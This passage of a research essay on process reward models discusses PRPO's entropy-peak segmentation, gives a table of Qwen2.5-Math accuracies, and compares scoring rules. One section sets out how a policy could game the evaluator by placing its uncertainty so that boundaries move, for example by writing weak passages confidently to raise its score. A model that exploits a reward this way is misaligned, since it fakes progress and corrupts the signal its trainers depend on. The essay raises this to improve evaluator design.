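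*PRPO* measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

E = −Σ p ln p.

The published algorithm picks the five highest peaks, then drops any that lie fewer than ten tokens after one it has kept. A solution therefore gets at most six segments, and fewer if its peaks cluster.

The PRM scores each segment, and every token in the segment gets that score. Training subtracts 0.5 from this score, divides the result by 0.289, and adds a term for the correctness of the final answer. The two constants don't depend on how many segments other solutions have, which avoids the bias from pooled normalization described for *RL Tango*.

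| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None, with four worked examples in the prompt | 49.8% |
| GRPO on final answers | 61.2% |
| PRPO, entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| PRPO, segments of equal length | 29.8% |
| PRPO, random boundaries | 2.4% |

With equal or random segments, accuracy ended below that of the untrained model. *PRPO* attributes this to segments that mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so that every reward also reinforces or suppresses the wrong text. This is plausible, and it would explain why random positions did so much more damage here than in Liu and colleagues' selection test. In training, a poor score changes the policy rather than just the ranking of fixed candidates. But mixed segments don't explain why random boundaries were so much worse than equal segments, which also ignore the content.

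The size of the collapse may not reliably measure the cut's importance either, because the training method was fragile in other ways. When the constants 0.5 and 0.289 were replaced by averages from the current solutions, accuracy at first rose much as before, then fell almost to zero from the sixth epoch. *PRPO* also reports only one figure per splitting method, without repeated runs.

### Steering the evaluator's cuts through wording

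Both uncertainty rules use the policy's own token probabilities, so the policy influences the cut even though it can't place boundaries directly. Under a fixed threshold, a policy that becomes more confident gets fewer steps. If the PRM returns prefix values and the solution score is their minimum, removing boundaries can never lower the score. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing weak passages confidently. The limit of five boundaries in *PRPO* prevents step inflation, but a policy could still move the boundaries by being uncertain elsewhere, or reduce their number by clustering its uncertain tokens.

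*PRPO* considers whether entropy peaks might fade during training and cites evidence that high-entropy tokens generally become more uncertain while other tokens stay stable. This suggests the peaks will remain visible, but leaves open whether a policy would move them if doing so raised its reward.

A separate model with fixed weights could compute the probabilities instead. The policy would then have to change its wording to move a boundary, for example by adding or avoiding "however". The score would still be invariant to re-segmentation, because changing the wording is editing, but a policy could learn to exploit such edits. Keeping step markers out of the text that the model reads is just as important, because a line break can change the probabilities of the tokens after it and shift later boundaries.

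In their survey, Zheng and colleagues suggest that models could learn to mark units of their own reasoning with special boundary tokens. If the policy produces these tokens, it again controls where the reasoning is cut. They also suggest a critic that continuously monitors the policy's internal states and intervenes when the reasoning goes wrong. This would eliminate discrete steps, but scoring a solution would still require a rule for combining the critic's readings over time.

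### Whether longer arguments should score lower

An invariant product still penalizes a longer argument, which has more chances of error, but it does not penalize extra line breaks. If a solution makes 40 inferences, each correct with probability 0.99 given that the earlier ones are correct, the product of accurate scores is 0.67 whether the solution is cut into 40 steps or ten. A shorter argument with only ten such inferences would score 0.90.

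Whether extra inferences should lower a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Checking an answer by a second method adds inferences that could be wrong, so it can lower the probability that every statement is correct, but it can also raise the probability that the final answer is correct. A prefix value should rise after a successful check, even though the solution is longer.

| Method | What invariance requires | Cost | Remaining weakness |
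|---|---|---|---|
| Product of correctness scores | Scores obey the chain rule | Needs very accurate calibration | Small errors accumulate with step count |
| Minimum | A merged step gets its lowest part's score | Ignores all but the worst step | Accurate probabilities usually violate the condition |
| Last score, cumulative correctness | Markers do not affect the reading | Needs labels for whether everything so far is correct | One misjudged final reading decides the score |
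| Last score, prefix value | Markers do not affect the reading | Loses the location of errors | Accepts right answers from faulty reasoning |
| Sum of value changes | Markers do not affect the readings | Total contains only the start and end values | Credit for each token still depends on the cut |
| Token-weighted mean | A merged score is the weighted average of its parts | Dilutes short but serious errors | Padding raises the score |
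| Average over many cuts | Random cuts depend only on the text | May need many PRM runs | Unfamiliar cuts; sentence breaks still matter |
| One verdict | The judge reads text without markers | Loses the location of errors | Depends on judging a long text correctly |
| Boundaries placed by the evaluator | A fixed rule and model, applied without the writer's markers | Uncertainty rules need token probabilities | The policy can steer the cuts through its wording |
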